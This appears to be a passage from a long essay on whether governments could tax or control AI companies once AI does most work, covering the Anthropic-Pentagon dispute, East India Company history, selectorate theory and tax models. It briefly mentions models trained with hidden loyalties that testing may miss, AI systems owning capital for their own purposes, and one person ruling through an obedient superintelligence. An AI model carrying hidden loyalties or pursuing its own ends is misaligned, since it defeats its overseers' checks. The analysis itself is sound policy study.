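Suppose Alder's founder refuses to hand over half of her profits. The treasury's easiest response is to get a court order freezing Alder's bank account. Alder needs that account to pay its staff, its electricity supplier and the firms that make its chips, so such a company usually pays long before the police are involved. The threat weakens as a company depends on fewer outsiders. If Alder had its own power stations and robot factories, it could operate for a while with its account frozen, though it would still have to buy advanced chips from another company.

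If the founder still refuses, the state can send the police to her data centres. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city, and the grid operator can disconnect it. But a trained model is a set of files, and she might copy it abroad before the police arrive. She would then need a foreign data centre to run enough copies to earn much, and the government there could make its own demands. Moving abroad helps her only if some country promises to leave her alone and keeps that promise.

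Many governments have no important data centre to seize, but they can restrict a company's access to customers in their territory. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

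Suppose Birch earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. The largest fine would then equal 15% of a year's European revenue, and Birch would probably rather pay than leave. If the EU demanded half of Birch's worldwide profits every year, leaving might be cheaper. The EU could accept Birch's departure if Cedar offered Europeans an equally good model, but it might have to demand less if Birch had no rivals.

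The EU's new powers are only months old, so companies have had little time to test them. An earlier, milder test was the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Refusing did not exempt Meta from the EU's AI Act, whose duties also apply to companies that don't sign the code.

A government can also cut off supplies to a company in another country, as the United States does by restricting chip exports to China. Such controls stop working once that country can make equally good chips.

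A government could also take the company over. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do this without Congress, and the owners got their mills back. Congress could nationalise an AI company by law, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation.

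Automation would make seizing a company more useful to a government. It gains little from a steel mill if the steelworkers stop working. But if AI did all the work at Alder, the government could keep the company running without the cooperation of any employees.

A government's last resort is armed force. Companies almost never push a government that far, because no AI company today could defend a data centre against an army, though one large company once had its own army.

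### How Parliament took control of the East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the mid-eighteenth century it was fighting wars in India, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *The Anarchy* (2019), by the historian William Dalrymple, puts the company's army at around 200,000 men by 1803, twice the size of the British army.

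British ministers soon wanted a share of the money. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. Within five years, a famine in Bengal, heavy military spending and a financial crisis in Europe had left it unable to pay, and it asked the government for a loan.

Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and used the loan to gain some control over it. Parliament limited the company's dividends until it repaid the money. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general of Bengal with a council of four, and named the first people to hold these posts. The directors in London also had to show ministers the letters they received about revenue, government and war.

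Ministers could now read about what the company was doing, but they could not easily change it. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed handing control of the company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, and the House of Lords rejected it after King George III let it be known that he would regard its supporters as his enemies. William Pitt's weaker India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control that could rewrite the directors' orders on government, war and revenue, but left the directors in control of trade and most appointments.

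Even so, orders from London took months to reach India, and neither the directors nor the ministers fully controlled the army while it was winning wars there. The Act of 1784 condemned schemes of conquest, but governors-general went on conquering.

An Act of 1833 ended the company's trade and left it to govern India on behalf of the Crown. Shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, funded by Indian taxes. In 1857 many of the company's own Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown. Some of the company's European soldiers objected that they had not been consulted, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

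Parliament needed 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to take over the East India Company, which had an enormous army. It succeeded even though it had no rival company to turn to. But the company's directors and many of its shareholders lived in London, within easy reach of the courts. The company also needed loans, the Royal Navy's protection, and Parliament's agreement whenever its charter ran out, usually every twenty years. Its soldiers were mostly Indians, thousands of miles from Westminster, and had no reason to attack Parliament.

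An AI company with an army would be more dangerous in most of these respects. Its robots could be in the same country as the parliament and could act within hours. The company might be too rich to need a loan, and its robots, unlike soldiers, wouldn't leave the army. Parliament's approach of passing a new law every few decades would also work poorly with a company whose power doubled every year.

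The outcome was not much of a victory for the Indians who paid the taxes, either. Power passed from a company to a government, and neither answered to them. They had no vote in 1773 and still had none in Parliament in 1858.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought publicly over who decides what an AI model may do. The department had agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

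The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If the company didn't agree within three days, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

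Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic far more than losing its contract did, because it could frighten the company's customers and suppliers. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Taken literally, the ban might even have deprived Anthropic of its computers, because Amazon and Google, which both supply the Pentagon, own most of the chips it uses.

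The government later retreated on this point. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though it agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

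Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case also covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, even if the motive is good.

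Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to Anthropic's request, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

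Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has yielded on the two restrictions. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, and the Pentagon avoided the restrictions by turning to other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the ban. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

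The Pentagon had fewer than eight alternatives to Anthropic, because the eight companies on its list include Nvidia and Oracle, which mainly sell chips and computing power. The list includes only three of the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX), but three were enough to make Anthropic replaceable.

Replacing Claude still took time. Trump's order allowed six months to phase it out, and he threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if the company didn't help in the meantime. The military had just called Anthropic a danger, but still needed it for those months. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model it offered for defending software against attack, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. So an agency may overlook a dispute with a company that has something its rivals can't yet match.

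Having several companies to deal with would help a treasury less than it helped the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted AI and could buy it from OpenAI, but a treasury can't collect one company's tax from another.

Rivals do make Alder easier to threaten, though, because shutting it down would do less harm to the country. Suppose five equal companies run an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. If the government shuts Alder down for a month, the country loses at most a fifth of a month's output, or 1.7% of the year's, and less if the other four take over some of Alder's customers. If Alder were the only company, the country would lose 8.3% of the year's output, and every hospital might close. Alder's founder would know this and might not believe the threat.

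### An accord and an inquiry

Companies have resisted less when governments asked for less. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. The companies made small concessions, and the government made one too by accepting promises instead of rules. Anthropic signed only seven months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products.

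The Federal Trade Commission has stronger tools, because it can legally compel companies to hand over documents. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The government could not avoid a clash by changing supplier, since the inquiry covers the whole industry. But the inquiry was still in progress, so it is weak evidence that the companies would obey an expensive order at the end of it.

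### Who gains when the army needs fewer soldiers

The War Department says that over 1.3 million of its staff used its AI platform in the first five months. They mostly seem to have used it to do their jobs faster, and the military is still staffed by people. If AI replaced those people, either the supplier or the commander could gain power, depending on who could switch off or change the systems.

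If the tax office ran on models in Cedar's own data centre, Cedar could switch them off the week before its tax bill was due. Cedar could not do this if the government ran its own copies. The California court found that Anthropic was in this weaker position. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it to do. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing.

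A supplier can still influence a model through training before handing it over. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the Washington judges' concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because of how Anthropic had trained Claude. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch an open refusal, but a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes would be much harder to find.

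The government also depends on the supplier for better models, because a model doesn't improve after delivery. If progress is slow, a general can manage with last year's model, and Cedar has little to bargain with. If progress is very fast, last year's model may be useless against a foreign army, and Cedar could refuse to deliver the new one until parliament lowered Cedar's taxes. The general could then ask Dogwood for a model, provided Dogwood was not too far behind.

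Within the government, automation would move power from those who carry out orders to those who give them. Legislatures and courts would lose the most, because few people work directly for them. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Anthropic could benefit from its court victory in California because officials generally still obey judges. If AI systems ran the federal agencies and put the president's orders first, a ruling for Anthropic could have no effect.

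### When the government becomes the only controller

The two uses Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would both help a government rule without public consent. Its refusal was therefore a small check on the state, but it had little effect because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon for any lawful operational use. Competition between suppliers makes it hard for one company to defy or restrain a government, whether that government is good or bad.

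If all five leading companies had refused to help with surveillance, the Pentagon would have had to give in or compel them. But if companies can agree to refuse that, they can also agree not to pay a tax.

Some people think companies should have no such veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders, and they could change their terms at any time. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he objected that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. If he is right, it would be better for the legislature to write the two restrictions into law than to hope that every future supplier insists on them, although a legislature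 run by the president's allies might decline.

The tools that force a company to pay tax can force it to do other things. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Likewise, a government that can close Alder's data centres over an unpaid tax bill may also be able to close them because Alder won't spy on the opposition. If all five companies obeyed such threats, the government would be the only controller, even though the companies could still have separate names, shareholders and offices.

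In principle, a state can tax companies without commanding their AI, because the tax office only needs to see a company like Alder's accounts and take its money. A law could let the state close a data centre only for unpaid tax, only with a judge's approval, and only for as long as the debt lasts. The British example is not encouraging. Parliament took a share of the East India Company's money in 1767, then began reading its letters, then rewrote its orders, and finally took its army. Each step had its own reasons, and it would have been hard to say where to stop.

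Emergencies make such limits harder to keep. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military supplies during a war. That may be reasonable for a few months, but governments could use the same argument for decades if a race with China lasted that long.

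People still make it harder for governments to use these powers as they please. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers were supplying the Pentagon.

Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* suggests, as Carvalho does, that big technology companies could gain influence over a government that depends on taxing them. If five companies funded the government and the government decided whether they could operate, ministers and founders would have strong reasons to settle their disputes privately, and voters might struggle to tell which of them had made a decision.

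## Whether the controllers would share without being forced

Ministers and founders who settled their disputes privately might still choose to look after everyone else. If AI made the world rich enough, this would cost them very little.

### What an income for everyone would cost

The world produced goods and services worth about $118 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. Paying each person $50,000 a year would cost $410 trillion, about three and a half times what the world produces. But if output grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, the payments would take only 3.5% of it.

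| World output compared with 2025 | Output per person | Share needed to pay everyone $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $14,400 | 347% |
| 10 times | $144,000 | 35% |
| 100 times | $1.44 million | 3.5% |
| 1,000 times | $14.4 million | 0.35% |

The starting figures don't matter much. Using the IMF's forecast of $126 trillion for world output in 2026 would lower the 3.5% to 3.2%, and using the Census Bureau's projection of 10.6 billion people in 2092 would raise it to 4.5%. The growth rate matters far more, because output takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3% a year but less than 18 years at 30%. The money might also buy less than it does now. Robots can build more houses but can't add land in central Paris, where billionaires could outbid anyone who lived on $50,000.

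A share of 3.5% looks modest next to the third of national income that governments in OECD countries collect, but they spend nearly all of that at home. Rich countries have usually given only about 0.3% of their income in foreign aid. Paying each American $50,000 would take about 0.6% of an American economy that had grown a hundredfold. A controller who cared only about Americans could easily afford that and give nothing to the other 96% of humanity.

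### Why a ruler might prefer to pay his friends

The people who control transformative AI would need a reason to share, even if sharing cost them little. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a ruler wants above all to stay in power. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the people whose support he can't do without. The coalition might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a junta. He can reward its members with private favours, such as cash and government contracts, or with public goods such as clean water, which everyone else enjoys too.

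Suppose a ruler has $1 trillion. He can divide it among his coalition or spend it on a public programme worth $5,000 to each person in the country. If the coalition has 1,000 members, dividing the money gives each of them $1 billion, so none of them will want the programme. If it has 100 million, each still gets $10,000. Members are better off with the programme only when the coalition has more than 200 million people.

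A democratic majority might therefore choose favours too. In a country of 300 million, just over half the people could vote themselves about $6,700 each, even if the programme would be worth $5,000 per person, or $1.5 trillion to the country as a whole. If the programme were worth $20,000 per person, a coalition of 50 million would be large enough to prefer it. In the full theory, rulers mix the two kinds of spending, because even a military ruler benefits from public services such as a working water supply.

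A universal income is a particularly bad deal for a small coalition. If ten controllers paid $410 trillion to the public, each would get $50,000 of it back, compared with $41 trillion each if they divided the money among themselves. By this reasoning, they would pay for pandemic monitoring, which also protects them, long before they paid for pensions.

The size of the coalition also has little to do with the number of controllers. One government that needs 70 million votes has to please far more people than ten companies that each answer to a majority shareholder. A single elected government could therefore be much better for the public than several companies run by their founders, as long as votes still decided who governed.

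Even the coalition's members get less if they are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs ten generals and can choose from a thousand. A general who helps a rival take over has perhaps a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition, so the ruler can keep him loyal with a small reward. If there are only twenty generals to choose from, the chance is 50%, and the ruler has to offer more. A ruler with AI officials could replace any of them with a copy, and might need to please only the few people who could change the AI's instructions.

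One of the book's examples is King Leopold II, who ruled both Belgium and the Congo Free State. In Belgium he needed an elected parliament, and the country restricted child labour during his reign. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled as his private property from 1885 to 1908, he needed only a small armed force and some officials. He paid them from rubber and ivory, which Congolese people had to collect under threat of mutilation and death.

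The statistical evidence is less clear than the example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that countries with larger coalitions provided more public goods, but they measured coalition size partly with data that political scientists also use to score democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that their book had not properly separated coalition size from democracy, and that many of its results disappeared after correcting for this. The original group then retested the theory and still found an effect of coalition size, but the evidence comes from rulers who needed soldiers and taxpayers.

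### A settled bandit needs something to steal

A ruler with a tiny coalition may still build roads if he takes a share of what the roads help people produce. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, by Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson (1996), develops Olson's comparison between a roving bandit and a stationary one. The roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while the stationary bandit robs the same village every year, so he leaves people enough to plant the next crop and keeps other bandits away.

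If this bandit becomes a king and takes half of all output, he gains from any project that raises output by more than twice its cost. A $1 billion road that adds $3 billion to output brings him $1.5 billion, so he builds it. A $1 billion school that adds $1.5 billion brings him only $750 million, so he doesn't build it, even though the country would gain. He must also expect to keep his throne long enough to collect. If he fears a coup next month, he may do better to seize what he can now, even if that reduces future output.

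The argument fails if people produce little. If AI did nearly all the work, the same school might add $10 million to output, and the king would get $5 million of that. He would still have strong reasons to build power stations, and he might build them on land where those people lived.

McGuire and Olson apply the same reasoning to a majority that taxes everyone and pays itself the proceeds. Suppose the country would produce 100 units without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit. A majority that earns half of the country's income gains nothing from such a tax, because it loses more from the lower output than it takes from the minority. If it earns 40%, it does best with a tax of about 17%. If it earns nothing, it does best with 50%, which is also the rate a selfish king would choose.

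Voters who lost their jobs would have a strong reason to tax the five companies heavily, but not so heavily that production collapsed. As long as voters remained in charge, no longer being needed as workers would make them more eager to redistribute.

### Ten thousand powerholders, or a million

The models so far assume that everyone is selfish. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) instead asks how many people should hold power if some of them want to do good. It uses several simple models to look for the number most likely to lead to a future close to the best possible.

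In the main model, people bid for the resources of space in an auction. "Bodhisattvas", named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space empty. Most people are easygoers, who want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't bid for distant ones. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources, so with three bodhisattvas and one rival, the value is three quarters.

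The table shows the expected value if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds one "destroyer" per million people, who can ruin everything on their own.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
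| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

A group of ten will almost certainly include no bodhisattva. A larger group probably includes one, but beyond some size, adding people only raises the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought is very unsure how common these people are. Its estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from one person in four to one in a million, and it thinks that anyone being able to destroy so much alone is fairly unlikely.

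A second model is closer to the tax question. Suppose each powerholder values a dollar spent on the poor a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on himself. None of them will give alone. If ten agree to give a dollar each, each loses a dollar and gets a result he values at one cent. If 2,000 agree, each gets a result he values at $2, so all of them gain. Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1962 to defend public spending on poverty. Forethought guesses that people value such shared goals somewhere between a millionth as much as their own projects and just as much, so adding powerholders makes deals more likely until there are about a million of them.

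But each of the 2,000 powerholders would rather let the others pay. A tax would make them all pay, so people who cared only a little about the public might vote for one even if none of them would give that much voluntarily.

Powerholders may also think more clearly if there are several of them, because they can be told they are wrong by equals whom a dictator could replace with flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. Increasing it further, up to about 10,000, makes it more likely that somebody will champion a rare but important moral idea.

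Overall, Forethought's models put the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The models assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from humanity. A group that seizes power is more likely to consist of colleagues who already agree, so a thousand employees of one AI company might bring little more variety than a handful. Forethought thinks the best number is probably above this range, partly because concentrated power is unfair and coups tend to put the wrong people in charge.

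The exact range is very uncertain, but one or ten powerholders would be too few under a wide range of assumptions. The eleven founders who hold much of the voting power at four AI companies would fall far short, and they are much more alike than eleven random people. But a future full of easygoers would score close to zero in the main model even if they gave everyone on Earth a comfortable income, so the second model is more useful for judging whether people could pay their rent.

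### The case for a single ruler

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues that fewer controllers might be safer. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he imagines one person who commands an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and has no rivals. He thinks past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Many kings risked torture and death if they lost power, and officials lied to them. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

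An unrivalled ruler with superintelligent advice would be safe and well informed, and would gain nothing by robbing anyone. The ruler could make everyone rich with a single instruction. Herd expects most people in that position to become kinder over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible person gaining control at 1 to 10%. He says he is unsure of these numbers, and would rather nobody built superintelligent AI until people had better plans.

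Of the alternatives, he most fears giving millions of people AI that can invent new weapons. He thinks someone would eventually use it, and that preventing this would take so much surveillance that whoever ran it would be in charge anyway. He also considers a few rival controllers riskier than one, because they would fear each other. But he prefers a small cooperative group to a single person, and thinks it would be much better still if the public directed the group.

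Herd debated this with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). Cousin_it points out that Leopold II treated Belgians well and Congolese people horribly, and thinks the difference in power mattered more than his character. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, while a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. Cousin_it answers that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and the result was no better for them. A ruler with resources to spare might also prefer to create new beings that he liked more than people.

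Cousin_it doubts that the AI would give honest advice, because rulers like flattery and would choose an AI that flattered them. He cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions as an example of a government that didn't want its AI to second-guess it. Like L Rudolf L, he also expects that if there were several rulers, those who spent the least on the public would win.

One reader of the debate thought comfort would make a ruler complacent, like a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a challenge. Another objected that Herd had shown only that powerful people hurt others when they profit from it, which is roughly what "bad" means. Herd replied that a ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than ill will, since helping people would cost him almost nothing.

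This is Herd's best argument, but a ruler could make people rich and still deny them any say in how they lived. The person who wins a struggle for absolute power is also unlikely to be typical. Herd accepts that such struggles favour bad people and make them worse, but he expects most of them to become better once they are safe.

Whether one ruler is safer than five depends largely on how much harm a single bad one can do. Five are riskier than one if any of them can act alone, and safer if a majority has to agree and most are unwilling, as with companies defying a state. Cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons, so that one person with a basement laboratory couldn't threaten the world. Herd answers that defence would have to beat every new weapon anyone invented. Neither has much evidence, because the weapons don't exist yet, but Herd's argument does little to support replacing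 an elected government with one man.

### What a pledge could pay for

Scott Alexander doesn't want a single ruler, but he expects the people getting rich from AI to share enough to keep everyone as well off as they are today. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that this would take 1% of wealth if the economy grows a hundredfold, and 0.0001% if it grows a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He expects the newly rich to give enough because many of them have said they want to give money away. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

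Alexander's 1% is lower than the 3.5% in the earlier calculation because it is meant only to maintain today's living standards. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it, shared equally, would give each person $14,400 a year. That would make most of the world richer and a software engineer in San Francisco much poorer.

One generous controller could still pay for a lot. Suppose five founders each personally received 18% of world output after it had grown a hundredfold, and one gave away a tenth of his income every year. Divided equally, his gift would give everyone on Earth about $26,000 a year. If the 18% were instead the profits of a company he controlled, and he received only 2% of them, the same pledge would give each person about $520 a year.

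Donors also choose where their money goes. A founder could keep his promise by funding medical research or protecting rainforests, and people without jobs would have no right to complain. He could also change his mind, unless he had made his pledge legally binding.

Alexander himself warns that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough, possibly for longer than their savings last. Even if output had doubled, paying everyone $50,000 would take 173% of that doubled output. Giving would therefore cost the givers most in the years when many people first needed help.

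### How generous rich and powerful people are

Some experiments support the optimists. *Giving behavior of millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) studied Dutch bank customers with over €1 million each, who were asked to divide €100 with a stranger on a low income. When the stranger had to accept whatever they offered, the millionaires gave away about €70 on average. They gave less when the stranger had leverage over them and could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

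But €100 is at most a ten-thousandth of these people's wealth. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what controllers would do if the public needed only a tiny fraction of output than if it needed 3.5%, let alone 35%.

Studies disagree about whether richer or poorer people are more generous. Paul Piff and colleagues (2010) asked 115 people to divide ten points with a stranger, and those who ranked themselves lower in society gave more. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) then ran eight studies with much larger samples from Germany, the United States and other countries, and mostly found that people of higher social class were more likely to donate and to help. The larger samples make the second result more convincing, but they include few billionaires.

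Power may affect people differently from wealth. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had volunteers play games in which leaders decided how much everyone earned. A leader could take more for himself by reducing the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose did this more often. In a second experiment, with 240 people, those who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them.

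This is weak evidence against Herd's claim that secure power improves people. The leaders played for small sums, and they had neither centuries to reflect nor a superintelligent adviser to tell them they were behaving badly.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, provides evidence about much larger fortunes. Its signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, found that the combined wealth of the 32 original American signatories who were still billionaires had grown by 283% since 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

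Some of the billionaires who promised to give away wealth have donated billions, but their investments grew faster than they gave. They can still keep the promise by leaving the money to charity in their wills. That would be little help to someone who lost her job decades earlier, and she could wait much longer if AI lets billionaires live for centuries.

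## What can be taxed when people earn little from work

A parliament that can tax billionaires doesn't have to wait for them to leave their money to charity. But rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing wages, so they would need to tax something else if their voters lost their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. In the second, most output goes into building more AI, and people consume only a small part of it.

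### Why taxes on wages bring in less and less

If wages make up 60% of national income, a 40% tax on wages raises 24% of national income. If AI reduces the wage share to 10%, the same tax raises only 4%.

Raising the rate would not make up the difference. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that any tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how much less people work when they take home less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. The maximum is then 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but 9.5% when the labour share is 10%. The government would have to tax wages at 95% to raise that 9.5%.

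These are shares of output, however, and 4% of an economy ten times as large as today's is more money than 24% of today's, so a government might still be able to pay pensions at today's level out of taxes on the few people who had jobs. But pensioners would fall further and further behind the people who owned the AI.

### Taxing what people spend

For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax, such as the value-added tax that many countries already have. People pay it whether they live on their wealth or their wages.

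A retired dentist with $100,000 in savings can buy $80,000 worth of goods if a 25% consumption tax applies to everything she buys. She could buy the same amount if the government instead took 20% of her savings at the start and didn't tax her purchases. Likewise, a nurse who spends her wages could buy the same amount under a 20% wage tax as under the consumption tax. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t / (1 + t) on wages and existing wealth.

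It also makes no difference when the dentist spends the money. If she waits until her savings have doubled, she can buy $160,000 worth of goods under either tax. With a 20% tax on investment income, she would pay nothing if she spent her savings at once, but $20,000 if she waited for them to double. Such a tax discourages saving, and an economy with less saving builds fewer robots and power stations, so Korinek and Lockwood would rather not tax the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need to make an investment worthwhile.

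If nobody works, a consumption tax can in theory make people as equal as voters want. Suppose one man owns everything, his neighbour owns nothing, and the government divides the revenue equally between them. The neighbour consumes a quarter of all goods with a 100% tax and three eighths with a 300% tax. His share approaches half as the rate rises.

In practice, people would try hard to avoid a 300% tax. They would buy on the black market or make things at home, like Carvalho's family with its robots. A government can recover some of the loss by putting higher taxes on the goods people use for the untaxed activity. For instance, it can't easily tax home-grown tomatoes, but it can tax gardening robots more heavily. If this is not enough, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital income as a second-best solution.

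Modest rates would be much easier to collect. By one estimate, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all present US taxes.

### Why economists like to tax rents

Suppose two companies, Alder and Elm, each need $10 billion, including a fair return for their investors, to build a model. Alder's model is so good that it brings in $30 billion, while Elm's brings in $11 billion. Alder has earned $20 billion in economic rent and Elm $1 billion. A tax of half the rent would still leave both companies with more than they needed, so both would build their models anyway. A 20% tax on sales would cost Elm $2.2 billion, which is more than its rent, so Elm wouldn't build its model.

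Governments could tax economic rents, which are income beyond what is needed to keep something in use. The classic example is income from land, because taxing a field doesn't make it disappear. Korinek and Lockwood also list income from radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets, as well as monopoly profits. They note that governments tax rents far less than economists recommend, partly because rents are hard to identify.

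A reward for taking risks can look like a rent. Suppose five companies each spend $10 billion on a race for a prize worth $60 billion, and each is equally likely to win. The winner seems to have a rent of $50 billion, but each company's expected prize was only $12 billion when it entered. If the government took 90% of the winner's apparent rent, the expected prize would fall to $3 billion, and no sensible company would spend $10 billion to enter. The government could avoid this by refunding 90% of the losers' losses, but voters might object to paying billions to companies whose models failed.

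Existing company taxes work roughly like a tax on rents, the profits above a normal return on investment. Companies can deduct the falling value of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which approximately exempts the normal return. A parliament that wants half the profits of five companies could therefore raise the rate of a tax it already has.

### When the owners can't spend it all

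A consumption tax misses wealth that nobody spends. If Alder's founder earns $100 billion a year, spends $1 billion including tax and reinvests the rest, a 100% consumption tax takes $500 million from her, or 0.5% of her income.

This is the second stage Korinek and Lockwood describe. In one version, AI systems own the capital and use it for their own purposes. In another, which could happen even if AI is obedient, a few people own the AI industry and already have everything they want to buy. The number of controllers therefore affects which tax would work. Ten thousand owners will probably spend a larger share of their income than five owners with the same total wealth, so a consumption tax would raise more from them.

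If so little of the money is spent on consumption, the government has to tax the capital itself, including its normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the owners' capital starts at $100 trillion and grows 20% a year before tax. A 20% tax takes $24 trillion in the first year and leaves $96 trillion, less than there was at the start. A 4% tax takes $4.8 trillion in the first year, but the capital keeps growing, and by the tenth year this tax raises more each year than the 20% tax would.

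In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4% a year. If an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich, it makes sense to collect more of the tax early, and the best rate is about 11% in one example. Both rates are much higher than they sound because they apply to the whole stock of capital every year. Both results also assume that the capital can't leave the country.

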